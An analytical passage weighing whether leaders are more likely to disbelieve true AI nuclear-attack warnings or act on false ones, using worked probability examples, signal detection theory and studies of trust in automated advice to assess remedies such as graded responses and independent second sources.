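The F-14 identification came from the crew. An operator reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport the airliner had left and had picked up a signal from a military aircraft there. Others reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship when their own system showed it climbing. The captain's large display did not show altitude, so he depended heavily on what his crew told him. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and his ship shot the airliner down only about seven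 minutes after it took off.

The inquiry thought that stress and the expectation of an attack led crew members to distort the data unconsciously. It also suggested that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. This supports part of Kahn and colleagues' argument, since relying more on the machine would probably have saved the airliner. But there is little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis. They believed they were reporting what their instruments showed, so telling them to trust the system more might have changed nothing. A display that made the aircraft's climb obvious would have been more likely to help.

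## Whether disbelief or overtrust is the larger risk with AI nuclear warnings

No government has ever received a true AI warning of nuclear attack, and no experiment has tested how leaders would respond to one, so the case that they would wrongly reject it has to rest on argument. That case is weak when leaders are deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch is probably much more likely than a disbelieved attack and, for most nuclear powers, would do far more harm. It is stronger for precautions that would do little harm if the warning were false, such as moving aircraft.

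### What an AI nuclear warning would be

A tactical warning from AI would be a judgment that an attack had begun. The system would combine satellite and radar readings faster than officers can, and might report that eight missiles had left a Russian base and would land in 25 minutes. A strategic warning would be a forecast of an attack. The system might search satellite images, intercepted messages and records of troop movements, then report a 30% chance that an enemy would strike within two weeks.

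Ground radars can confirm or contradict a tactical warning, though perhaps only after 15 minutes. Officers have no comparable check on a forecast, which depends on what an enemy leader intends. The wording of a warning can hide this difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". A system could display either message after detecting the same trucks beside a missile, but only the red one includes an inference about the trucks' purpose.

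### AI in nuclear warning in 2026

The Federation, an American think tank, based its report on a workshop with 30 specialists in February 2025. The specialists said the United States already used older AI, which follows rules written by programmers, to combine data from several command centres for tactical warning. The country was probably also exploring machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data for itself. The Federation could not establish whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Much of the nuclear command network, which has more than 200 programmes, was too old to run modern AI. The participants knew of no American guidance on where AI should be allowed.

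Public accounts do not suggest that much had changed by late 2026. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and treats better data processing and checking as improvements AI could bring. Secret programmes may be further along.

Strategic warning is easier to hand to AI because it needs no connection to the nuclear command network. Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine for an American government client, with 80% certainty four months beforehand. The company says it also alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches. In January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy for giving leading AI models to all three million of his department's personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly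 launches military operation over AI-generated information*. An analyst using a chatbot could therefore contribute to a nuclear warning even if no warning centre had installed AI.

Governments' public promises about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern who decides whether to use the weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all stated that humans should keep control of that decision. These promises rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but a human in control can still believe a false alarm or dismiss a true one.

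### The argument for disbelief as the larger risk

The argument needs four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Some AI warnings of nuclear attack will be true.
2. Leaders will discount these warnings more than they would discount the same warnings from people.
3. The discount will change what leaders do.
4. The resulting harm will exceed the harm from acting on false alarms.

### Whether any of the warnings will be true

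Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an attack on one of them is possible, though nobody knows how likely. If a country's chance of being attacked is 1 in 1,000 per decade, its chance over a century is about 1%. A leader might also receive a true warning of missiles launched by accident or without permission.

However, an AI system might also give no warning before a real attack, which is a separate problem from leaders disbelieving a warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025), Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not end surprise attacks. He points out that the necessary data are often missing. Some targets are hard to spy on, classification rules keep information apart, and an adversary's own AI can plant false data. Brenner expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts but not to replace human judgment.

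Brenner's essay *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) gives an example from 1962. A political disagreement had stopped American U-2 spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks an AI system that had learned only from history would tend to make the same mistake. The danger is greater for nuclear attack, since there has never been an attack with nuclear missiles for a system to learn from.

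Brenner also argues that political forecasting is harder than weather forecasting because governments react to one another. A government that expects an attack may put its forces on alert and so persuade the enemy to call it off. The forecast would then look false even though it had been useful.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) found that no AI system could reliably predict when an international crisis would break out, mainly because such crises are rare and poorly recorded, and often depend on the decisions of individuals, which can be impulsive. AI models have improved enormously since then, so the overall finding may be out of date, though even a better model cannot detect a decision that an enemy leader has not yet made.

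Rhombus Power's prediction about Ukraine is some evidence on the other side. It would be better evidence if the company had also published how many invasions it predicted that never happened. American intelligence officers reached the same conclusion at about the same time without leaving the decision to a machine.

These doubts apply mainly to strategic warning. A rising missile gives off heat whatever its owner intends, so a system that detects launches could well give a true warning if an attack came. It would almost certainly also give false warnings, and probably many more of them than true ones.

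### Whether leaders would discount a warning because it came from a machine

The experiments do not settle whether disbelief or overtrust is the larger risk. Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human officers than from AI, but West Point cadets treated the two alike. In Tao's simulated nuclear crisis, a reliable AI led many people to launch on a false alarm.

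The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also disagreed. Some thought national leaders would be slow to trust AI because most leaders are fairly old. Others said leaders often accept AI more readily than their subordinates do. In a background paper for the workshop, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought people were unlikely to contradict an AI system that reported a nuclear launch. In a footnote, he acknowledged that people might distrust and underuse AI.

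Brenner argues that the more consequential a decision is, the less people will want a machine to make it alone. This is plausible, but a president can refuse to let software decide on nuclear war and still believe its report of missiles in flight. Brenner also warns of a "seductive belief" in AI's strategic judgment, which would make overtrust the more likely error.

Another reason to doubt that leaders would discount an AI warning is that they may not know AI produced it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to CNN's account, reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start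 a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had prepared it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The account relies on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. If the account is right, the analyst trusted the chatbot too much, and the commanders trusted a report apparently without knowing where it came from. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. A warning of nuclear attack could reach a president in the same way,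 under an analyst's name, and the president would have no reason to trust it less than any other warning.

The incident could also have the opposite effect later, by making officers suspicious of the next report that turns out to have come from a chatbot. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how people can go from trusting a technology too much to trusting it too little. Early on, they expect more from it than it can do. Accidents and disappointments then reduce their trust while the technology continues to improve, so that it works better than they believe, which Horowitz calls the trust gap. With enough experience, their expectations come to match what the technology can do.

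Horowitz illustrates a trust gap with leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loading and repeating rifles. Surveys from almost a decade ago also suggested that soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

On this account, leaders would wrongly discount AI warnings during a trust gap but not before or after it. Horowitz considers the early period of overtrust the most dangerous for nuclear stability. But the stages are only a rough model, and Horowitz acknowledges there is no good evidence yet on how AI affects the risk of nuclear war.

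Officers may also never learn from experience how far to trust a nuclear warning system. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast by seeing how often it is right. Officers watching for a nuclear attack will, with luck, see only false alarms and long periods when the system correctly reports nothing. They will learn to believe the system when it reports nothing and to doubt it when it warns of an attack. In peacetime they would usually be right to do so, but the same habit could mislead them badly in a crisis.

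The premise also depends on leaders trusting people more than machines, which may not be true of dictators. Horowitz argues that autocrats may come to favour AI because they often distrust their own soldiers. Stalin suspected his agents of serving Britain or Germany. A ruler like him might believe software more readily than an intelligence officer, though he could still suspect that an enemy had tampered with it.

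Some distrust would affect human and machine warnings alike. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands American special operations forces, fears that enemies' use of AI for deception will undermine leaders' confidence in digital information, according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*. A president who suspected that a satellite photograph was fake would doubt a warning based on it, whether a person or a program had interpreted the photograph. Such suspicion makes disbelief more likely in general, but it does not show that leaders will distrust AI warnings more than human ones.

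### Whether the discount would change the decision

A leader can undervalue a warning and still make the right decision. In the invented warning system from the discussion of Bayes' rule, an alarm meant a 1% chance of attack in calm times and 91% in a crisis. Suppose the leader distrusts AI and treats its alarm as only a tenth as strong as it is.

| | Calm times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of attack if the leader trusts the alarm** | 1% | 91% |
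| **Chance of attack after the discount** | Just under 0.1% | Just under 50% |
| **Dispersing aircraft (threshold 0.1%)** | Changes from yes to no | Yes either way |
| **Launching, with submarines at sea (threshold 99%)** | No either way | No either way |
| **Launching, with only vulnerable missiles (threshold 50%)** | No either way | Changes from yes to no |

Even a tenfold discount changes only two of the six decisions, both narrowly. It never changes whether a country with missile submarines at sea should launch, because that country should not launch on this alarm even if its leader trusts it completely.

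Other evidence would often make a president's distrust of the AI system irrelevant. If ground radars also detected the missiles, even a president with very little trust in the system could conclude that an attack was under way.

Radar confirmation takes time, and a president with ten minutes to decide might spend most of them waiting for it, losing the extra time that a faster system was supposed to provide. Horowitz thinks quicker detection could let leaders think more carefully, but this would work only if they trusted the system enough to start thinking at its first alarm. Some specialists at the Federation's workshop feared that quick analysis by AI might instead encourage quick decisions. Delay would do the most harm where a precaution itself takes several minutes, such as getting bombers off the ground or the president out of the capital.

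### Comparing the losses from each error

Suppose a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering a nuclear attack in the next decade, and its leader has a 45% chance of disbelieving a true AI warning of it. The chance that an attack comes and the leader disbelieves the warning is then 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200. Suppose also that the system gives five false alarms in the decade, each with a 1% chance of leading to a launch. The chance of a launch on a false alarm is then about 5%, roughly 110 times as high.

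The 45% is roughly the rate at which the West Point cadets rejected correct advice, according to the researchers' own count, which is doubtful. But the result hardly depends on this figure. Even if the leader disbelieved every true warning, a launch on a false alarm would still be 50 times as likely as a disbelieved attack.

The 1% matters much more. The two errors would be equally likely only if the chance of launching on each false alarm were about 1 in 11,000. It may be that low, since several people would have to make mistakes in succession and no false alarm has ever led to a launch. But the record is far too short to show this with 95% confidence, which would require about 33,000 false alarms without a launch.

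The example also assumes that the leader can distinguish true alarms from false ones, believing 55% of the true ones but launching on only 1% of the false ones. A leader who couldn't tell them apart and launched on 1% of all alarms would fail to act on 99% of real attacks, but a mistaken launch would still be about 50 times as likely as a failure to act on a real attack. A leader who launched on 55% of all alarms would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake within the decade.

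The risk from each error depends on its likelihood and the harm it does. The next table multiplies the two, using the relative harms from earlier examples. For dispersal, it assumes that leaders respond to all five false alarms. The last row uses Blum and Paté-Cornell's ratio for Pearl Harbor.

| Response | Harm of responding to a false alarm : harm of disbelieving a true one | Expected loss from false alarms | Expected loss from disbelief |
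|---|---|---|---|
| Launching, with submarines at sea | 99 : 1 | 4.95 | 0.00045 |
| Launching, with only vulnerable missiles | 1 : 1 | 0.05 | 0.00045 |
| Dispersing aircraft | 1 : 999 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Dispersing aircraft, with the Pearl Harbor ratio | 1 : 100,000 | 5 | 45 |

Each response has its own scale, so losses can be compared only within a row. For launching, false alarms are the larger risk by a factor of 11,000 for a country with submarines at sea and by a factor of 111 for a country without them.

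For dispersal, the larger risk depends on how much worse it would be to lose the aircraft than to disperse them needlessly. If it would be 999 times worse, false alarms still do 11 times as much harm as disbelief, because only about one alarm in 5,000 would be true. If it would be 100,000 times worse, disbelief does nine times as much harm as false alarms. The two risks are equal at about 11,000 times. Starting the bombers' engines needlessly does less harm than needlessly sending them to other airfields, so disbelief is more likely to be the larger risk for engine starts, provided that the crews can still get away in time.

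These figures also show that a government trying to reduce disbelief would have to be very careful not to increase overtrust. Suppose a campaign to build trust in AI reduced the leader's chance of disbelieving a true warning from 45% to 25%. For the country with vulnerable missiles, the campaign would do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of launching on each false alarm from 1% to more than 1.004%.

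### Why strategic warning is different

A leader who believes a strategic warning may be able to prevent the attack, which is no longer possible once missiles are in flight. Disbelieving a strategic warning is therefore more harmful than disbelieving a warning that missiles are already in flight. But believing a false strategic warning can also do harm, because the precautions a leader takes may alarm the other side.

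Suppose the decade's five false alarms and one possible true warning are all strategic warnings, and that precautions have a one in three chance of preventing a real attack. A 0.045% chance of disbelieving a true warning then adds a 0.015% chance of a nuclear war that precautions would have prevented. Responding to all five false alarms would add the same risk if each response had only a 1 in 33,000 chance of provoking a war.

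Nobody could know whether a large, visible alert would be safe, so disbelief is most likely to be the larger risk for precautions that an enemy would not notice or find threatening, such as pointing more satellites at a missile base, keeping a successor away from the capital or telephoning the other government. A leader who thinks the AI is probably wrong can still take all of these precautions without much risk.

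### Vulnerable forces, decapitation and an enemy who expects disbelief

The comparison so far covers an ordinary decade, but the case that disbelief is the larger risk is much stronger when a country is in a crisis and its nuclear weapons could not survive a first strike. With the earlier warning system, which gave one false alarm in 100,000 hours, a two-week crisis would carry about a 3% chance of attack and only a 0.3% chance of a false alarm. If the leader disbelieved true alarms 45% of the time, the country would have about a 1.5% chance of losing its weapons unused. Launching on every alarm would carry at most a 0.3% chance of starting a war by mistake. If the government thought the two outcomes equally bad, disbelief would be more than four times as large a risk as overtrust.

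More countries could find themselves in this position. Horowitz describes how AI might help an enemy track mobile missile launchers with drones or detect submarines with sensor networks. Horowitz doubts this will be enough to destroy them, because launchers can move while a strike is on its way and the oceans are very hard to monitor. But a government can become nervous without losing its second-strike force. Some specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought China was enlarging its arsenal because it feared its existing weapons might not survive.

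An attack that kills a country's leaders, known as decapitation, could prevent retaliation even if weapons survive, because submarines on patrol cannot retaliate if everyone with the authority to order it is dead. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to address this problem. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. A president who dismissed a true warning and stayed in the capital would make decapitation easier.

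However, the danger of decapitation is mainly a reason to protect the people who can order a launch. Moving the president or a successor onto an aircraft does little harm if the alarm is false, so even a small probability of attack justifies it. The danger is a reason to launch immediately only if the warning is too short for any of these people to escape and nobody elsewhere has the authority to respond.

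An enemy might be more willing to attack if it expected the leader to disbelieve the warning and hesitate. It could also cause false alarms until officers stopped taking the AI system seriously, then strike. The earlier calculation leaves out these effects because it treats the chance of attack as fixed.

In the ordinary decade, an enemy's hope that the president would disbelieve a warning would have to raise the chance of attack by about five percentage points to match the 5% risk of a mistaken launch. That increase is 50 times the chance assumed for all attacks. It is implausible for a country with submarines at sea, because an attacker would expect retaliation even if the president ignored every warning, though it is more plausible for a country that could lose all its weapons at once.

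Such a country might be tempted to automate its response so that nobody could hesitate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But an automatic response that kept a leader from rejecting a true warning would also keep anyone from rejecting a false one, as Petrov did.

Even the crisis example depends on two assumptions that are easy to dispute. The leader must know how reliable the system is in a crisis, when there is the least evidence about it, and false alarms must not become much more frequent. If exercises, jamming or hacking made them ten times as frequent, the chance that an alarm was true would fall from 91% to about 50%, and the argument for launching would disappear.

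The example also treats losing the weapons unused and starting a nuclear war as equally bad. A government may see them that way before an attack, because the threat to retaliate is supposed to prevent one. But once the enemy's missiles are in flight, launching would kill a great many people in the other country without stopping the incoming warheads. It might destroy some missiles the enemy had kept in reserve, but if deaths on both sides are counted, a mistaken launch would still be a much worse error than losing the weapons unused.

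Horowitz gives another reason to doubt that disbelief would be the usual mistake in these countries. He expects governments that are less confident in their second-strike forces to take more risks with AI, and mentions North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples. The governments with the most to lose from disbelieving an AI warning may therefore also rely on AI the most.

### Distrust of a correct report that no attack is under way

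Distrust of AI can also cause a launch on a false alarm, if the alarm comes from another source and leaders dismiss an AI system's correct report that no attack is under way. The crew of the Vincennes seem to have misread their combat system's correct data by accident, but a president who distrusted the software could reject such data deliberately.

In the earlier crisis example, the chance of attack fell from 91% to 9% when a second, independent sensor gave no warning. If that sensor is an AI system and the leader gives the lack of warning only a tenth of its proper weight, the leader will still put the chance at about 50%. If the country's missiles are vulnerable, that higher estimate could lead the leader to launch instead of waiting.

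Distrusting an AI when it correctly identifies a false alarm could easily add more risk than disbelieving true alarms, because false alarms are much more common than attacks. Suppose the decade's five false alarms come from older equipment, and an AI system correctly contradicts each one. If trusting the AI would reduce the chance of a launch from 1% to 0.1% each time, distrusting it adds about 4.5 percentage points to the risk of a mistaken launch over the decade. That is 100 times the 0.045% chance that an attack occurs and leaders disbelieve the warning.

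Horowitz recognises that a trust gap could stop leaders from using AI to identify false warnings, which would make accidents more likely, but also that a small gap might protect them from believing an AI system's own false alarms. It would be sensible for a country with secure submarines to give more weight to the system's reports of no attack than to its alarms when deciding whether to launch, since it would lose comparatively little by wrongly waiting. A country with vulnerable missiles would take a much larger risk by doing the same, because an enemy might disable or deceive the system before attacking.

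## Ways to reduce disbelief without increasing false belief

If a government told its officers to trust AI warnings more, they would reject fewer true warnings but believe more false ones. Signal detection theory separates this kind of change, in how readily people believe warnings, from an improvement in how well they can tell true warnings from false ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each warning gives its recipient an impression of how strong the evidence is. True warnings seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some false warnings seem stronger than some true ones. In the simplest version, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for true warnings and one for false. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves' averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong the evidence must seem for the recipient to believe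 a warning.

Suppose a recipient gets 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are true.

| Sensitivity | Criterion | True warnings believed | False warnings believed | Number believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Midway between the averages | 84% | 16% | 8 true, about 160 false |
| 2 | Laxer | 98% | 50% | 10 true, about 500 false |
| 3 | Midway between the averages | 93% | 7% | 9 true, about 70 false |

With the laxer criterion, the recipient believes one or two more true warnings and about 340 more false ones. With higher sensitivity, the recipient believes about one more true warning and 90 fewer false ones.

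Researchers can calculate sensitivity from the two percentages:

sensitivity = z(share of true warnings believed) − z(share of false warnings believed)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It is 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%, so the sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2.

Requiring less evidence before acting on a warning is sometimes the right remedy. An officer who demands near-certainty before making a telephone call should demand less, even though he will then make more needless calls. But requiring less evidence before launching missiles would be extremely dangerous, so a remedy for disbelief should either improve people's ability to tell true warnings from false ones or lower the evidence required only for responses that do little harm.

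### Showing the data behind a recommendation

Shereshevsky reports that in the Israeli targeting experiments, more detailed information about the target eliminated the preference for human advice. The study's abstract, which Schneier reprinted, adds that explanatory features led personnel to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. This might reflect higher sensitivity, but the task had no right answers, so the extra information may only have made personnel more willing to accept the AI's advice.

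One experiment suggests that reducing disbelief can also increase false belief. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI gave an overall verdict on each car, and it was right 75% of the time. Participants who also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications accepted more of the correct advice, but also more of the wrong advice.

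The separate verdicts influenced participants' decisions when the verdicts agreed with each other, but hardly at all when they conflicted. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement made the AI no more likely to be right, but participants still treated agreement as proof. An officer might likewise give too much weight to two matching analyses from the same model.

Written explanations did slightly better. They raised acceptance of correct advice by about five percentage points and of wrong advice by about two, but Mishra and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Both changes tended to improve decisions overall because the AI was usually right. Nuclear alarms are nearly always false, so making leaders more likely to accept any alarm, whether true or false, would make their decisions worse.

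Raw evidence may help more than an explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Most named these documents as their most useful source, and people who trusted the AI less tended to rely on them more. If the sensor readings are on the same screen as an AI alarm, an officer who distrusts the alarm might therefore check them instead of dismissing it. In June 1980, sensor readings helped American officers recognise a false alarm within minutes.

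However, checking takes time. When Warren and colleagues ran early trials without a time limit, some participants concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim, about half the time a president might have to decide on a launch.

Another option is to show how confident the AI is. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that this made people rely on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what higher sensitivity requires. But it can work only if the system is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and Petrov's computer gave its false alarm the highest reliability rating.

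### Letting trainees see the system fail

Trainers can reduce overtrust by letting people experience a system's mistakes. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated alarm. During training, some of them experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who experienced the misses later made fewer omission errors, but they followed the system's wrong diagnoses just as often. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The plant experiment suggests that training can prevent some omission errors, but with so few participants it is weak evidence against the review.

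Seeing failures can also cause disbelief, as it did in Tao's simulated nuclear crisis. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. *Understanding algorithm aversion* reports a similar result, though its participants did not prefer human advice in general.

The kind of failure trainees see probably matters. A trainee who has seen the system miss an attack learns not to rely on its silence, but has no reason to doubt its alarms. False alarms do lead people to doubt later alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers often set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Operators then see so many false alarms that they respond more slowly or less often. Lowering the threshold may therefore make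 users require more evidence before they believe an alarm.

Nuclear warning officers also need practice with true alarms, which they can get only in simulations. But if half the simulated alarms are true, officers may come to expect half of real alarms to be true. Exercises should therefore teach them which observations distinguish an attack from a malfunction, and remind them how rare attacks are.

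A more ambitious approach is to adjust the advice to each person's trust. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had doctors diagnose 30 cases with help from a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each one. When their trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers then gave people reasons why the AI might be right when their trust was low, and reasons why it might be wrong when their trust was high. Across the experiments, which also tested ordinary people on science questions, this reduced both kinds of error, by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced only overtrust.

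This method moves each person's criterion in the direction it needs, so it can reduce both errors without making anyone better at recognising a good diagnosis. But it requires knowing how much trust each person has and how much they should have. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from people's behaviour and had to ask them. The doctors also learned the right answer after every case, whereas a warning officer would have no series of real attacks to learn from.

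### Independent second sources

A second source raises sensitivity if its errors are independent of the first source's. Two independent sources, each with a sensitivity of 2, have a combined sensitivity of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. With a midway criterion, the recipient would believe 92% of true warnings and 8% of false ones.

A simpler method is to count how many sources give an alarm. Suppose there are two independent sources, and each gives an alarm in 84% of attacks and in 16% of cases when no attack is coming. At least one would give an alarm in 97% of attacks and in 29% of cases with no attack. Both would give an alarm in 71% of attacks and in only 3% of cases with no attack. An alarm from either source could be enough for a minor precaution, while a dangerous response should require alarms from both and usually much more evidence.

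Sankaran (2019) explains in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* that the American warning system already combines satellites with radars. An AI that reads both sets of data and gives one verdict could hide a disagreement between them. Officers should therefore still be able to see each sensor's result separately.

People can be independent sources too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. Neither person sees the AI's answer. Using more than 41,000 existing judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos, they compared this procedure with the usual one, in which a person receives the AI's advice and makes the final decision. The procedure with separate judgments was more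 accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

This table shows how often people sided with the AI in that study and in the used-car experiment. The sensitivities are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

| Situation | Sided with correct AI | Sided with wrong AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, overall verdict only | 70% | 58% | 0.31 |
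| Used cars, separate verdicts shown | 75% | 64% | 0.30 |
| Person whose own judgment the AI contradicted | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Second person, judging independently | 71% | 53% | 0.48 |

The independent second person was about twice as likely as the advised person to side with a correct AI, but was also far more likely to side with a wrong one. Sensitivity hardly changed, and the procedure improved accuracy mainly because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. When an officer doubts a nuclear alarm in calm times, the officer will nearly always be right, so letting an independent colleague decide could increase false belief. Using the colleague's judgment as further evidence would be safer, especially if the colleague has access to different data.

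### Devil's advocates and protected dissent

After the failure of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its main assessments. The department is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". It writes papers challenging the accepted view and can send them straight to the head of military intelligence and other senior officials, so other analysts cannot block them.

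The department still existed in 2023 but did not prevent the surprise of 7 October. According to Israeli press reports, its head had questioned in the preceding weeks whether Hamas was deterred, but did not predict the invasion. If so, the department did part of its job but did not persuade senior officers. One failure can't show that the department is useless, since it may have corrected bad assessments on other occasions when nothing newsworthy followed.

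The main weakness of assigning a devil's advocate is that the advocate will disagree whether or not an attack is coming, so a leader learns nothing from the disagreement itself. The practice raises sensitivity only if the advocate finds facts or explanations that the other analysts have missed. Leaders may also listen politely and then dismiss the argument because making it is the advocate's job. In experiments, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed prompted better thinking than people assigned to disagree.

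Protected dissent channels are meant for people who sincerely disagree. Since 1971, the US State Department has had one that lets diplomats send objections to senior officials without fear of punishment. In July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the message and replied, so the channel delivered the warning, but it could not ensure a full government response in time.

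When people can dissent safely, each warning deserves less weight, because they will send more weak warnings along with the good ones. Fitin's warning to Stalin deserved more weight because giving it was dangerous. But safe dissent also makes silence more informative. If Thiokol's engineers had felt free to object again before the Challenger launch, their silence would have been a much better reason for confidence.

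Hierarchy can discourage objections in a nuclear crisis too. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop at which specialists played through a simulated crisis. Participants said that objecting became socially difficult once a group had begun to agree, and that confident speakers often influenced decisions more than the data did. Because a written channel is too slow for a ten-minute decision, a duty team could instead have each officer record a probability that the warning is real before hearing the commander's view, with the most junior speaking first.

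### An AI that argues against an attack

Sankaran proposes an AI that plays devil's advocate. When sensors indicated an attack, it would look for evidence that the alarm was false and present the case for restraint. It would learn from past false alarms. Part of the appeal is that the AI could contradict a general when a junior officer might be afraid to.

If the AI argued for restraint whatever the evidence, it would only give leaders a stricter criterion. That might be useful for the decision to launch, which needs a very strict one, but harmful if it also persuaded a president to stay in the capital during a real attack. To raise sensitivity, the AI would have to look for specific discrepancies, such as command posts receiving different missile counts, and report when it found none.

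Training an AI to tell true warnings from false ones would be difficult because there are no real nuclear missile attacks on record. A program that called every alarm false would be right about every alarm in its training data. An enemy who knew which discrepancies the AI looked for could also create them before attacking.

Leaders might also ignore an AI counter-advocate. At the workshop, groups tended to accept the AI's output when it matched what they already thought and otherwise set it aside. This is only suggestive, because Pogrebna and Paul report participants' reflections, not measured decisions. But leaders already convinced of an attack would most need a counter-advocate and may be the least likely to listen to it. A checklist of observations they could verify themselves would probably persuade them more than an argument from a machine.

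### Graded responses

A leader can use different criteria for different responses, taking minor, reversible steps at a low probability of attack and irreversible ones only near certainty. At a sensitivity of 2, a criterion that accepts only about 0.1% of false warnings would catch 16% of true ones. That would be a terrible rule for starting bombers' engines but might be a sensible part of the rules for launching missiles. The same leader could start the engines under the laxer criterion, which catches 98% of true warnings.

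A graded system reduces the harm from disbelief without requiring anyone to become more trusting. NATO's sceptics, for example, agreed to plan for a Russian invasion that they still thought unlikely. Officers would also have less reason to report doubtful evidence as certain. Petrov called his alarm a malfunction when he thought the odds were about even, but under a graded system he could have reported that he did not know.

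A commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI warning. They ask whether the response is visible to others, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their options before they understand the situation. For some possible responses, the answers are roughly these:

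| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a successor out of the capital | Barely | Yes | No | No |
| Starting bombers' engines | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Sending more submarines to sea | Probably | Yes, over days | No | A little |
| Publicly accusing the enemy | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Launching missiles | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

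Russia's response to a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995 was graded in this way. Its warning system detected the rocket, and officers reportedly activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear launch. This prepared him to decide without committing him to a launch, and within minutes it was clear that the rocket was no threat.

Governments should decide in advance which steps to take in response to a warning and what evidence each step requires. Otherwise, a leader who dreads the last step may dismiss a warning that justifies only the first. Governments will rarely have reliable probabilities, so the rules would have to refer to things officers can observe, such as whether a second sensor has confirmed the launch.

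### When precautions alarm the enemy

The main objection to graded responses is that an enemy may mistake precautions for preparations to attack. RSIS notes that extra surveillance can look like a search for targets, and that talks meant to reassure allies can suggest that a coalition is forming. A participant in the nuclear workshop said that "we always interpret our own caution as signalling discipline" but suspect provocation when the other side does the same.

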